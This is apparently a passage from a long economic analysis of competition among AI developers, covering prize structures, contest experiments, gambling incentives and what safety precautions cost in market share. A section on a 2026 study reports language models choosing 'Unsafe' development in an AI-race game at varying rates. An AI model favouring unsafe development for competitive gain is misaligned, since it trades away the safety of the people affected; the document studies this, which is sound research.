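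The way prizes are split matters for AI developers mainly because it affects how much money they have left for safety. If outcomes depend heavily on luck, a market with decent rewards for second and third place leaves developers more to spend on precautions. But if the developer that invests the most almost always wins, making the top two prizes equal could speed up capability progress and leave nothing extra for safety.

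### Jumps and slopes

A ranked prize changes only when two rivals change places. If the $30 billion market pays the developers A, B and C, with capabilities of 105, 100 and 95, by rank in the ratio 60/30/10, A receives $18 billion, B $9 billion and C $3 billion. If B improves to 104, it still receives $9 billion. Two more points take it past A and double its revenue. If the market is instead divided in proportion to capability, the first four points bring B about $260 million and the next two about $130 million. Even at r = 20 in capability, where the corresponding gains are $5.2 billion and $2.8 billion, B's revenue rises without a sudden jump.

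Luck smooths the ranked prize too, as long as the developers have not yet seen their results. An extra point slightly raises a developer's chance of moving up, as it does for Lazear and Rosen's workers. The jump returns once developers know roughly where they stand, for instance when their models are nearly finished and they can estimate their rivals' scores well. A developer just short of the next place may then also be tempted to gamble.

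Customers partly determine whether developers compete for rank or for a proportional share. Cason and colleagues point out that proportional payments require a measure of how much each contestant achieved, while a ranking requires only their order. Buyers create a prize for rank if they choose the top model on a leaderboard, but something closer to a market share if they try several models and weigh the differences.

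How much a firm loses by being cautious depends on whether prizes are ranked or proportional. Suppose B could make its model safer by reducing its capability from 100 to 96. Under the ranked prizes it would still be second and would lose nothing, whereas in the proportional market it would lose about $270 million a year. But if B were already at 96 and C were at 95, giving up two points would make B fall behind C, which would cost it $6 billion under the ranked prizes and about $140 million in the proportional market.

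## Why people overspend in contest experiments

The spending formulas assume that contestants want only money and know how to get it. Economists have tested these formulas since 1989 by paying volunteers to compete in laboratories, and the volunteers usually spend much more than predicted. Dividing the prize among contestants tends to reduce the overspending but not eliminate it. If companies behave the same way, AI developers who share a market will have less money for precautions than the theory suggests.

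The most direct comparison is the 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues, in which 144 students at Purdue University played 20 rounds under each of the three rules in their model: best performance, lottery and proportional shares. Every round, the computer matched each student with a random opponent. Each player received 100 francs of laboratory money, worth $2.50, and chose an effort between 0 and 100 to compete for a prize of 100 francs. An effort of e cost e²/100 francs, so an effort of 50 cost 25. The random factor in performance lay between 0.5 and 1.5 for half the students (low noise) and between 0 and 2 for the rest (high noise).

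| Rule and noise | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance, low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Lottery, low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Share, low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Best performance, high | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery, high | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Share, high | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

The effort figures understate the overspending, because cost rises with the square of effort. Each player won 50 francs on average, so average spending is 50 francs minus average profit. With low noise, players spent 22.9 francs in the share contest instead of the predicted 12.0, and 30.3 in the lottery, two and a half times the prediction. Under the best-performance rule they spent 43.3, less than the predicted 50.

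The theory ranked the best-performance and share contests correctly but exaggerated the gap between them. It predicted that dividing the prize, instead of giving it all to the best performer, would cut spending by 76 percent with low noise and 61 percent with high noise. The actual reductions were 47 and 28 percent. The theory also predicted equal spending in the lottery and the share contest, but the students spent 24 percent less in the share contest with low noise and 13 percent less with high noise.

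People usually overspend in lottery contests. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviews 30 studies, 28 of which found significant overspending. The median excess was 72 percent. With that excess, each firm in the earlier example of three firms, a prize of 100 and r = 1 would spend 38.2 instead of 22.2 and lose 4.9 instead of making 11.1. In ranked-prize tournaments, by contrast, average effort is usually close to the prediction. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, concludes that most predictions about how behavior changes with the rules hold up despite the overspending. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts contestants' earnings.

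### Conflicting results for shared prizes

Cason and colleagues were surprised by the overspending in their share contests, because several earlier experiments had found behavior close to equilibrium. In one of these, *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) had groups of four students compete for 80 francs. They compared lotteries with share contests, and linear costs with convex ones, keeping the predicted effort at 15.

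| Cost and rule | Actual effort | Predicted spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, lottery | 26.2 | 15.0 | 26.2 |
| Linear, share | 23.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| Convex, lottery | 29.0 | 7.5 | 39.4 |
| Convex, share | 17.7 | 7.5 | 12.9 |

Effort came close to the prediction only in the share contest with convex costs, and even there players spent 72 percent more than predicted. With linear costs, the average player in the share contest spent more than the 20 francs an equal share was worth.

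Convex costs probably help because they make excess effort more expensive. If the other three players choose 15, a player who chooses 20 gives up 0.4 francs of profit with linear costs and 1.2 with convex costs. But the Purdue experiment also had convex costs, so they can't explain the larger excess in its share contests. Cason and colleagues point to the random factor. A player in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues could see exactly what share a given effort had earned, while the Purdue students saw a result that depended on both effort and luck. The Purdue students also lost little by overspending. Against an opponent who chose the predicted effort, choosing 45 instead of 35 reduced a 38-franc profit by about 2 francs.

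Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013), in *Resource allocation contests*, found the opposite ranking, with lower spending for a single prize than for a shared one. Theory predicts this for cautious contestants, and people's dislike of losses helped predict their spending in the single-prize contest but not in the shared one. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier version of the study, *Resource Allocation Contests*, Schmidt, Shupp and Walker (2006) report that no distribution of attitudes to risk could produce the pattern of play they observed. A low spending limit may also have left players little room to overspend. Sheremeta's survey lists a 2005 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, apparently the same project, in which players could spend no more than 20 on a prize of 72.

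Cason and colleagues also cite Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss, who found behavior close to equilibrium in share contests. According to Sheremeta, they also found less overspending when people played against computers whose choices they knew in advance. Sharing the prize thus seems to reduce overspending most when contestants can see what their spending achieves and what their rivals are doing. AI developers know much less about the return on a research budget, so the noisy Purdue share contests are probably the better comparison.

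### Who enters

A developer also has to decide whether to compete at all. In a 2010 experiment, Cason and colleagues asked students to add up sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes. The students could accept $0.40 per correct answer or enter a contest for $20 against the recorded scores of three earlier participants. Before choosing, they saw how well those three had done at the piece rate.

When the prize went to the best score, 41 percent of students entered, compared with 62 percent when contestants split it in proportion to their scores. Nearly all the difference came from students who faced strong opponents. If one of the three was a "superstar", only 7 percent entered the winner-take-all contest, but 51 percent still entered the share contest. Against weaker opponents, more than 90 percent entered under either rule. After adjusting for ability, entrants solved about as many problems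 under both rules.

This agrees with the theory that laggards survive more easily when decisiveness is low. But the students also entered too often. In 36 percent of entries, they could have expected to earn more from the piece rate, while only 8.5 percent of decisions to stay out were mistaken. A shared AI market may therefore contain more developers than a winner-take-all race would, and more than it can profitably support.

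### Mistakes

Confused players tend to overspend because the spending limit usually leaves more room above the equilibrium than below it. Sheremeta describes an experiment in which four players competed for 120 francs and the equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Players averaged 29.3 when they could spend up to 60, and 21.0 when the limit was 40. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20.

Mistakes could also explain why overspending gets worse in larger groups. Lim, Matros and Turocy, whose results Sheremeta reports, found an excess of 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Predicted spending per player falls from 25 percent of the prize with two players to 19 percent with four and 10 percent with nine. These figures imply that a player spent between 30 and 33 percent of the prize at every group size, so players barely reacted to having more rivals,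 and the nine together spent almost three times the value of the prize. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report the same rise with group size in pooled data from 30 contests. They also report that overspending first rises and then falls as players receive more money to spend, which is harder to attribute to random choices.

Wrong guesses about rivals cannot explain amounts this large, because at r = 1, spending more than a quarter of the prize is never the best response to what rivals do. People also overspend when they see a rival's choice before making their own.

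In the 30 rounds that Chowdhury and colleagues ran, overspending fell with practice during the first half and then mostly leveled off. A model of random errors, in which players make a mistake less often the more money it loses them, fitted the share contests well. It did worse in the lottery with convex costs, where it predicted that the most common effort would be below 15, but most players settled on efforts between 20 and 30.

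### Wanting to win

After the paid contests, the Purdue students received another 100 francs and could compete for a prize of zero. Almost 60 percent put in some effort, though for many it was a token amount. About 10 percent chose an effort of 60 or more, and these students also put in about 9 points more than the others in the contests for money.

Spending on a worthless prize is imperfect evidence that the desire to win explains the overspending. Some students may have competed because the experimenter seemed to expect it. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* adds that people who misjudge how much to spend on a valuable prize may misjudge a worthless one too.

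The estimated effect is also small. Each extra point of effort for the worthless prize was associated with 0.07 extra points of effort in the share contest and 0.13 in the lottery. Average effort for the worthless prize was roughly 18, so this accounts for about 1.3 of the 11 points of excess effort in the share contest and 2.4 of the 16 in the lottery. A better measure of the desire to win might show a stronger effect. Even so, that desire alone could explain the lottery results only if winning felt as good as receiving another 120 francs, which is more than the prize itself. The same feeling should have raised effort under the best-performance rule with high noise to about 74, but the students averaged 51.

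### Beating rivals and disliking inequality

A player may care about earning more than the others, even if that means earning less overall. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) analyzes contests in which strategies survive by outperforming rivals. With n players, spending is then n/(n − 1) times the usual equilibrium amount, so at r = 1 identical firms together spend the whole prize. Three firms competing for 100 would each spend 33.3 and make no profit.

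This prediction is close for the low-noise share contest at Purdue, where it implies spending of 24 francs and the students spent 22.9. But under the best-performance rule with high noise, it implies spending of 50 francs and the students spent only 29. It also gets the effect of group size wrong. The predicted excess falls from 100 percent with two players to 33 percent with four and 12.5 percent with nine, while Lim and colleagues observed that it rose steeply with group size.

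Dislike of inequality might explain why people spend less in share contests than in lotteries, since a lottery leaves the loser with nothing. Cason and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose between payments, such as $2 each or $3 for themselves and $5 for another person. Their choices did not predict their effort in any of the contests. But Sheremeta cites an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues in which spiteful and inequality-averse people worked harder to win, so the evidence is mixed.

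Sheremeta later tested several explanations together in an eight-part experiment, *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, the experiment found some support for all the existing theories, but impulsiveness mattered most. This fits the evidence for mistakes and suggests some people overspend because they don't stop to calculate.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence seems an obvious reason to spend too much, but in theory it can have the opposite effect. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, assume that players believe their own effort counts λ times as much as it really does. In the simplest contest, each of n equally overconfident players spends

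x = λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)²

With two players, any overconfidence lowers spending, because players who expect an easy win see little point in trying harder. With three players and a prize of 100, spending rises from 22.2 at λ = 1 to 25 at λ = 2, then falls back to 22.2 at λ = 4 and keeps falling as λ increases. This kind of overconfidence can't explain why pairs of players overspend, or why average spending exceeds a quarter of the prize.

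Overconfidence explains entry better. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that more overconfidence always brings more entrants, which fits the excessive entry in the 2010 experiment. They have not yet tested their model in a laboratory.

The result also depends on what people are overconfident about. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst assumed instead that a player underestimates the cost of effort, and found that this player puts in more effort while a realistic rival puts in less. In AI, a developer that overestimates what its research budget will achieve might choose a smaller budget, while one that underestimates the cost of a training run will spend more than it planned.

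### From students to companies

Mistakes are the best supported of these explanations, and larger stakes should give companies a strong reason to correct them. The Purdue students gave up a few cents by overspending. If three developers divide the $30 billion market at r = 1, and one spends 72 percent too much while the others follow the formula, it loses about $0.9 billion of its $3.3 billion annual profit. But a company gets far fewer chances to learn than a student who plays 30 rounds in an hour, and it can't see what a smaller research budget would have earned.

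Overspending can also hurt a company that uses good judgment. If the other two developers each spend 72 percent too much, the third should cut its spending to half the usual amount, and even then it would make only about $0.5 billion. Overspending by some developers can therefore reduce what a careful one can afford to spend on safety.

Non-monetary motives are harder to dismiss, because acting on them can be rational even when the stakes are large. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge in February 2023 that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Both remarks suggest that these leaders cared about who came out ahead. Nadella seemed to enjoy the rivalry,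 while Altman was concerned about who would control the technology. Someone with that concern might spend heavily to be first without getting any pleasure from winning.

These statements show that such motives exist, but not how much money anyone would give up for them. The students in the zero-prize contest gave up money to compete, while an executive can make such statements for free, perhaps to encourage employees or impress customers. Some apparent recklessness is also consistent with ordinary profit-seeking. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of being too slow was greater. Someone who cared only about money could say the same if the expected prize were large enough.

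If leaders value being first for its own sake, a shared market restrains them less than the formulas imply. Chowdhury and colleagues note that a proportional prize has no clear winner, which should weaken the desire to win. But only one developer can be first, even when customers divide their spending among several. Leaders who value that distinction may behave as if part of the prize were still winner-take-all.

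Investors who want profits have a reason to stop overspending. They can refuse to provide more money or replace the management, while students in experiments face neither threat. Investors have less influence when a founder controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, or when the company can pay for research out of its existing profits. A 2005 study by Malmendier and Tate, which Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite, found that investment depends more on available cash when the chief executive is overconfident. In a related laboratory result from Sheremeta's survey, people spend less in contests when they have earned their starting money than when the experimenter has given it to them. Investors may also share the executives' optimism and so fund the overspending instead of preventing it.

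## When firms gamble

A developer chooses both how much to spend and how uncertain its results will be. It can refine a proven training method, or spend the same money on a new one that might produce a breakthrough or nothing. Economists who study this choice distinguish effort, which raises the average result, from risk, which spreads the possible results more widely around the same average.

Whether extra risk pays depends on the shape of the payoff curve. Suppose a developer at a capability of 100 can take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it at 90 or 110. If its revenue would be $8 billion at 90, $10 billion at 100 and $11 billion at 110, the gamble brings $9.5 billion on average, less than the sure $10 billion. The curve bends downward (is concave), so the developer gains less if it wins than it loses if it fails. If revenue at 110 were $14 billion instead, the curve would bend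 upward (be convex) and the gamble would bring $11 billion on average. A firm that cares only about average profit, and not about risk itself, would decline the first gamble and accept the second.

### The turning point of a market share

If its rivals stand still, a firm's share s in a Tullock contest rises with its capability x at the rate r·s(1 − s)/x. Differentiating once more gives the bend:

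s″ = r·s(1 − s)·[r(1 − 2s) − 1] / x²

Only the square bracket can change sign. It is positive, and the curve bends upward, while

s < (r − 1) / (2r)

At r = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the curve bends downward everywhere and a firm gains nothing by gambling. The turning point is a share of 25 percent at r = 2, 40 percent at r = 5 and 47.5 percent at r = 20. It approaches 50 percent as r grows but never reaches it.

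Take the developers A, B and C again, with capabilities of 105, 100 and 95 and a market worth $30 billion. Either the leader A or the laggard C can take a gamble that adds or subtracts 10 points with equal chances, while the other two stand still. Their average revenues, in billions of dollars, are:

| r (in capability) | C plays safe | C gambles | A plays safe | A gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
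| 1 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10.50 | 10.48 |
| 5 | 7.61 | 7.84 | 12.55 | 12.53 |
| 20 | 2.68 | 6.47 | 19.84 | 16.98 |

At r = 1, the gamble costs either firm only about $20 million. At r = 20, gambling more than doubles C's average revenue. If unlucky, C falls from $2.7 billion to $0.3 billion, but if lucky, it draws level with A and takes $12.6 billion. B also gains from gambling, going from $7.5 billion to $10.9 billion. Only A, with about two thirds of the market, has a reason to be careful.

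### Fair in points or fair in percent

The gamble in the table is fair in points, because it leaves average capability unchanged. A research bet may instead be fair in proportion, multiplying or dividing capability by the same factor. If that factor is 1.1, C ends up at 104.5 or 86.4, which average 95.4, slightly above where it started. At r = 1, that small increase turns C's loss into a gain of about $11 million.

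On a logarithmic scale the "− 1" in the square bracket disappears:

d²s / d(ln x)² = r²·s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)

The turning point is now a share of one half for any value of r. The same is true of the logit form when the gamble is fair in points, because the logit form is the ratio form on a logarithmic scale. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where profits are exponential, the curve bends upward everywhere, and even a leader would gain from a gamble on its own capability.

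Whether a proportional market discourages gambling therefore depends on the scale used to measure capability. At r = 1 it does if the gamble is fair in units of capability, but if the gamble is fair in percent, it does not for any firm with less than half the market. For moderate gambles, the choice of scale matters mostly where little money is at stake. At r = 20 it moves the turning point only from 47.5 to 50 percent.

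### Large gambles and more rivals

The turning point applies to small gambles. A firm above it can still gain from a gamble that risks everything. Suppose three equal developers share the market at r = 2. Each has a third of the market, which is above the turning point of 25 percent, so a small gamble loses money on average. Now suppose one of them adopts a project that fails completely one time in three and otherwise raises its capability from 100 to 150. Its average capability is still 100. But it takes 52.9 percent of the market when the project succeeds, which makes its average share 35.3 percent and raises its average revenue from $10 billion to $10.6 billion.

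With n equal firms, some all-or-nothing gamble of this kind is worthwhile whenever r is above n/(n − 1). The steady spending equilibrium broke down above the same limit, and the arithmetic is the same, except that a firm now gains capability by risking its survival rather than by spending money. Small gambles are worthwhile only when r is above n/(n − 2), which is 3 for three firms and 1.25 for ten. With two equal firms, small gambles are never worthwhile. Extra rivals make both kinds of gamble more attractive because each firm has a smaller share to lose.

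In AI, the incentive to gamble on research results depends on r in capability, which can be 10 even where r in spending is only 1. Developers in such a market would spend moderately and could all survive, yet any with less than 45 percent of the customers would gain from a riskier research program.

### Risk as a way to save effort

Firms may also want risk because it weakens the competition between them. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, doubling the standard deviation of luck halves the value of an extra point of capability. Two equal contestants who both double their risk still each win half the time, but they have less reason to work.

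Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let contestants choose both the average and the spread of their output, and found a single equilibrium, with too much risk and little effort. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which extra variance carries no penalty and contestants choose unlimited variance and no effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that players pick their risk before their effort, so both can use the first choice to reduce the effort they need in the second. Overconfident players may choose less risk, because each believes that he is the favorite, and a favorite does better when luck matters less.

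Firms have much less reason to gamble when they share a market. In the model behind Cason and colleagues' 2020 experiment, moving from low to high noise raises each player's predicted profit by 25 francs when the best performance wins, but by only about 2 francs in the share contest.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which produces low risk and high effort. An employer might do that, but customers seem very unlikely to pay the most for the model of middling capability.

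### Leaders and laggards over time

A gamble also changes a firm's position for the next round. In the model in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, two firms compete over two stages of innovation. The leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to pick the riskier of two research paths that need the same effort on average. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied a race without an end and gave conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one.

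*Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* (Cabral and Anderson, 2007) presents the model closest to a market divided by relative capability. At every moment, each player earns an amount that rises smoothly with its lead, up to a ceiling. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a simple condition, both also take risks while they are close together, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

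That last result can't hold in a market of fixed size with two firms. Whatever one firm gains on average from a wider spread of leads, the other loses, so they can't both want it. Both can want it only if their total profit is larger when one is far ahead, for instance because a dominant firm no longer has to cut its prices. In that case, close rivals are reckless because of the prospect of dominance, rather than because they share the market.

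A laggard can also gamble by choosing a different method from the leader's. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, firms decide how to allocate a fixed amount of resources, and the laggard knowingly takes a less promising path because its results will be less correlated with the leader's. Suppose the leader is one step ahead and uses a method that works 60 percent of the time, either for both firms or for neither. If the laggard uses the same method, it never catches up. If it switches to an unrelated method that works only 40 percent of the time, it has a 16 percent chance of drawing level, because its method must work and the leader's must fail. The leader still pulls further ahead on average, since it has the better method. For AI developers, this sort of gamble might mean trying an unusual architecture, and it need not be dangerous.

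### Prizes by rank

With three equal contestants and prizes by rank, the temptation to gamble depends on how the second prize compares with the other two. Let one contestant choose a project so risky that it comes either first or last, with equal chances. Without the project, every place is equally likely. The gamble changes its average prize by

(V₁ + V₃ − 2V₂) / 6

so it pays if second place is worth less than the midpoint between first and last. Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, showed that an organizer can use a penalty for ranking last to remove the appetite for wasteful risk, while the prize for first place keeps up effort. In the three-firm example, a winner's prize of 100 and nothing for second place would call for a fine of 100 on whoever comes last. A firm that can go bankrupt might never pay such a fine in full, which weakens the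 deterrent.

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) leaves out effort. Each player privately watches the value of a project drift up and down at random and decides when to stop. A player whose project falls to zero is bankrupt and has to stop. The player who stops at the highest value wins the whole prize.

Nobody stops at once in equilibrium, even if the projects lose value on average. Suppose both projects start at 100 with no drift, and one player stops immediately. The other can continue until its project reaches either 101 or zero. It reaches 101 first about 99 percent of the time, and wins. The players must therefore be unpredictable. With n players, no drift and a start at 100, the chance that a player finishes below x is

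F(x) = (x / 100n)^(1/(n − 1))

for x between 0 and 100n. With two players, every final value from 0 to 200 is equally likely. With ten, the highest possible value is 1,000, but half the players finish below 2. Adding rivals thus produces a few spectacular results and a great many ruined projects, although the average stays at 100.

When projects lose value over time, losses are largest if the decline is moderate. For two players who start at 100, with random daily swings of about 1, Seel and Strack's formula implies an average final value of 97.2 if the projects lose 0.001 a day on average. The final value averages 91.4 at a loss of 0.01 a day, but 98.5 at 0.1 a day, because players quickly abandon a really bad project. A developer would thus be most likely to waste money on a research bet it knows to be slightly unpromising.

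Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, extended the model to prizes for every rank and proved that more unequal prizes lead to riskier play. For three players who start at 100 with no drift, the two calculations give:

| First / second / third | Gain from a first-or-last project | Chance of finishing below 50 | Average value of the best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | +16.7 | 41% | 180 |
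| 60 / 30 / 10 | +1.7 | 27% | 154 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | −8.3 | 18% | 135 |

The last column shows the case for gambling. When all customers can use the best product, they benefit from a wide spread of results, and Nutz and Zhang prove that a single prize always maximizes the expected top result. Someone who cares about the average firm or the worst one would want more equal prizes, and the worst firm is the one that matters for catastrophic risk.

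Players gamble even when there are two equal top prizes, because a tiny lead still brings a whole prize. A share contest with low decisiveness prevents this gambling. If two of Seel and Strack's players divided the prize in proportion to their final values (r = 1), both would stop immediately, and the same holds up to r = 2.

### What people do in the laboratory

Embrey and colleagues tested this model in an experiment. Each participant watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, with a downward tendency, and could stop it at any time within 90 seconds. The higher final value won €1.50. Participants gambled however strong the downward tendency was, and the moderate tendency produced the lowest final values, as the theory predicts. But the same pattern appeared when participants played alone, where stopping at once was the best choice, so some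 of the gambling in contests is not due to the contest.

Other experiments support parts of the theory. In a 2010 study that Embrey and colleagues review, Nieken and Sliwka gave one player a head start and found that players who were behind tended to take more risk. But *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* mentions another experiment by Nieken in which people avoided the more variable option even when it would have benefited them.

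The kind of risk may also matter. In an investment experiment by Dijk and colleagues, also reviewed by Embrey and colleagues, students who were behind bought assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead bought assets with a small chance of a large loss. Skipping a safety test resembles the leaders' choice because it brings a small, fairly certain gain in speed and a small chance of disaster. A leading firm that avoids research with a small chance of a large payoff may still skip the test.

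### Two experiments with an AI race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of online participants played competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The two players divided 4 units of money in proportion to their speed that round, and anyone who chose Safe paid 1 unit. Two Safe players therefore earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

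The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only the winner then risked losing their earnings from the race. The probability of losing them was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The experiment was completed by 97, 104 and 139 people in the three groups.

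Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 61.2 each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27.2 at 60 percent and 6.8 at 90 percent. At 90 percent, a player facing an opponent who always chooses Unsafe can do better by losing on purpose. If the player chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on, the player finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk and keeps 16.6 units.

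Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict participants' choices. In an exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move mattered most. Participants who had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

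Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of Unsafe by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 21 percent in another (p = 0.113). But after rounds in which a participant had chosen Unsafe, a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. It is difficult to separate cause from effect here, since choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead.

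Unsafe also differs from the gambles on capability analyzed above, because it always adds exactly half a step. The danger comes afterward, and only the winner faces it, so a lagging participant who chooses Unsafe gains speed and may never face the danger.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) put language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, seven models chose Unsafe at rates from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), compared with 56 percent for the human participants. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk level.

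The effect of lagging also differed between models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time in any position. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by a risk-taking executive, the model instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). The researchers suspect this happened because frequent Unsafe choices had put those players in the lead. Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of players grew, but this is a poor test of the theory about rivals. Any number of players divided the same 4 units per round, while Safe still cost each player 1 unit, so if five players all chose Safe, they would all lose money.

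It is also unclear how well models follow such a game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The results for the seven models describe how they respond to particular prompts, and would be weak evidence about the behavior of companies, or even of AI systems running companies.

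Both experiments combine running payoffs with a winner's prize, so neither isolates a share contest. The players split 4 units per round, about 36 over an average race, in proportion to speed, which is a share contest at r = 1. The 100-unit prize goes to whoever is ahead at the end, however small the lead. A participant who leads by 9.5 steps to 9 after nine rounds collects all 100 units, whereas a proportional split would give 51.4. An experiment that changed only this rule, and exposed losers to the same risk as winners, could show whether people who fall behind become more careful when the market is shared.

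## What a unit of safety costs in market share

Some safety precautions attract customers, but many slow the developer down. For example, a developer might use compute for testing that it could have used for training, or hold back a finished model to study it. Such precautions reduce the developer's market share by an amount that can be calculated from the contest formula.

Let p be a firm's market share, because s will stand for safety from here on. If a firm gives up one percent of its capability while its rivals stand still, its share falls by about

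r · p(1 − p)

percentage points. This is the formula behind the spending rule, applied to a loss instead of a gain. For three equal firms that divide $30 billion a year, the price is:

| r (in capability) | Share lost per 1% of capability | Revenue lost per year | Capability worth giving up to cut accident risk by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 points | $67 million | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.11 points | $333 million | 0.3% |
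| 20 | 4.44 points | $1.3 billion | 0.075% |

The last column assumes, as before, that lowering the risk of a private accident by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the firm. At r = 1, the firm would accept a model that is 1.5 percent less capable in exchange for that reduction. At r = 20, it would refuse almost any precaution that slowed it down.

A firm loses r(1 − p) percent of its revenue for each percent of capability it gives up for safety. Safety therefore costs a large firm a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small firm. At r = 5, giving up 1 percent of capability costs a firm with 60 percent of the market 2 percent of its revenue, and a firm with 10 percent of the market 4.5 percent.

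This is what a firm loses by taking the precaution alone. If all three firms gave up one percent of their capability together, their market shares would stay the same, and in a market of fixed size they would lose no revenue.

In a winner-take-all race, a developer that gives up capability for safety loses either nothing or the whole market. A developer that is five percent ahead can give up four percent of its capability and still win, but one that is half a percent ahead would lose all $30 billion by giving up one percent. Uncertainty smooths the expected loss, as it does for ranked prizes. If a developer thinks its lead over its only rival is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 percent, giving up one percent lowers its chance of winning by five percentage points. When two equal firms share a market at r = 20, a firm that gives up one percent likewise loses about five percentage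 points of market share.

### The price of a month

Many precautions take time. Suppose capability across the industry rises by 3 percent a month and r = 5. A developer that tests its model for an extra month while two equal rivals release theirs falls 3 percent behind and loses about 3.3 points of share, or $83 million for that month. If its research continues during the tests, the next model can come out on schedule, which ends the loss. If research stops during the tests, every later model is delayed too, and the developer loses about $1 billion a year for as long as it stays behind.

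In Gan's model, a lab that slows its research and reaches the final level of AI a month after its two rivals loses 1.7 percentage points, or 5 percent, of its one-third chance of the prize. The prize makes up half of what the lab stands to gain, so the lab loses 2.5 percent of the total, plus 0.25 percent in interest. To make up for this, the month would have to reduce the lab's cumulative hazard (a running total of risk, close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small) by 2.75 points. Because slowing down reduces only the lab's own third of the industry's hazard, the lab does so only if a month of delay by all three labs would cut the industry's hazard by about 8.3 points. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground to a rival, so a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

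Gan also varies how strongly the prize depends on arriving early:

| Decisiveness | Compute spent on capability research | Time to the final level | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Doubling decisiveness has a smaller effect than halving it, partly because the model fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, which limits capability research to 95 percent. The probabilities come from a scenario where the 75 percent figure is assumed, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

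Better safety research also gives the labs a reason to speed up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the probability falls only to 66 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves. In one example, a firm earns a logit share of a market that grows with its own capability. When the firms are level, one more unit of capability raises a firm's profit at a proportional rate of

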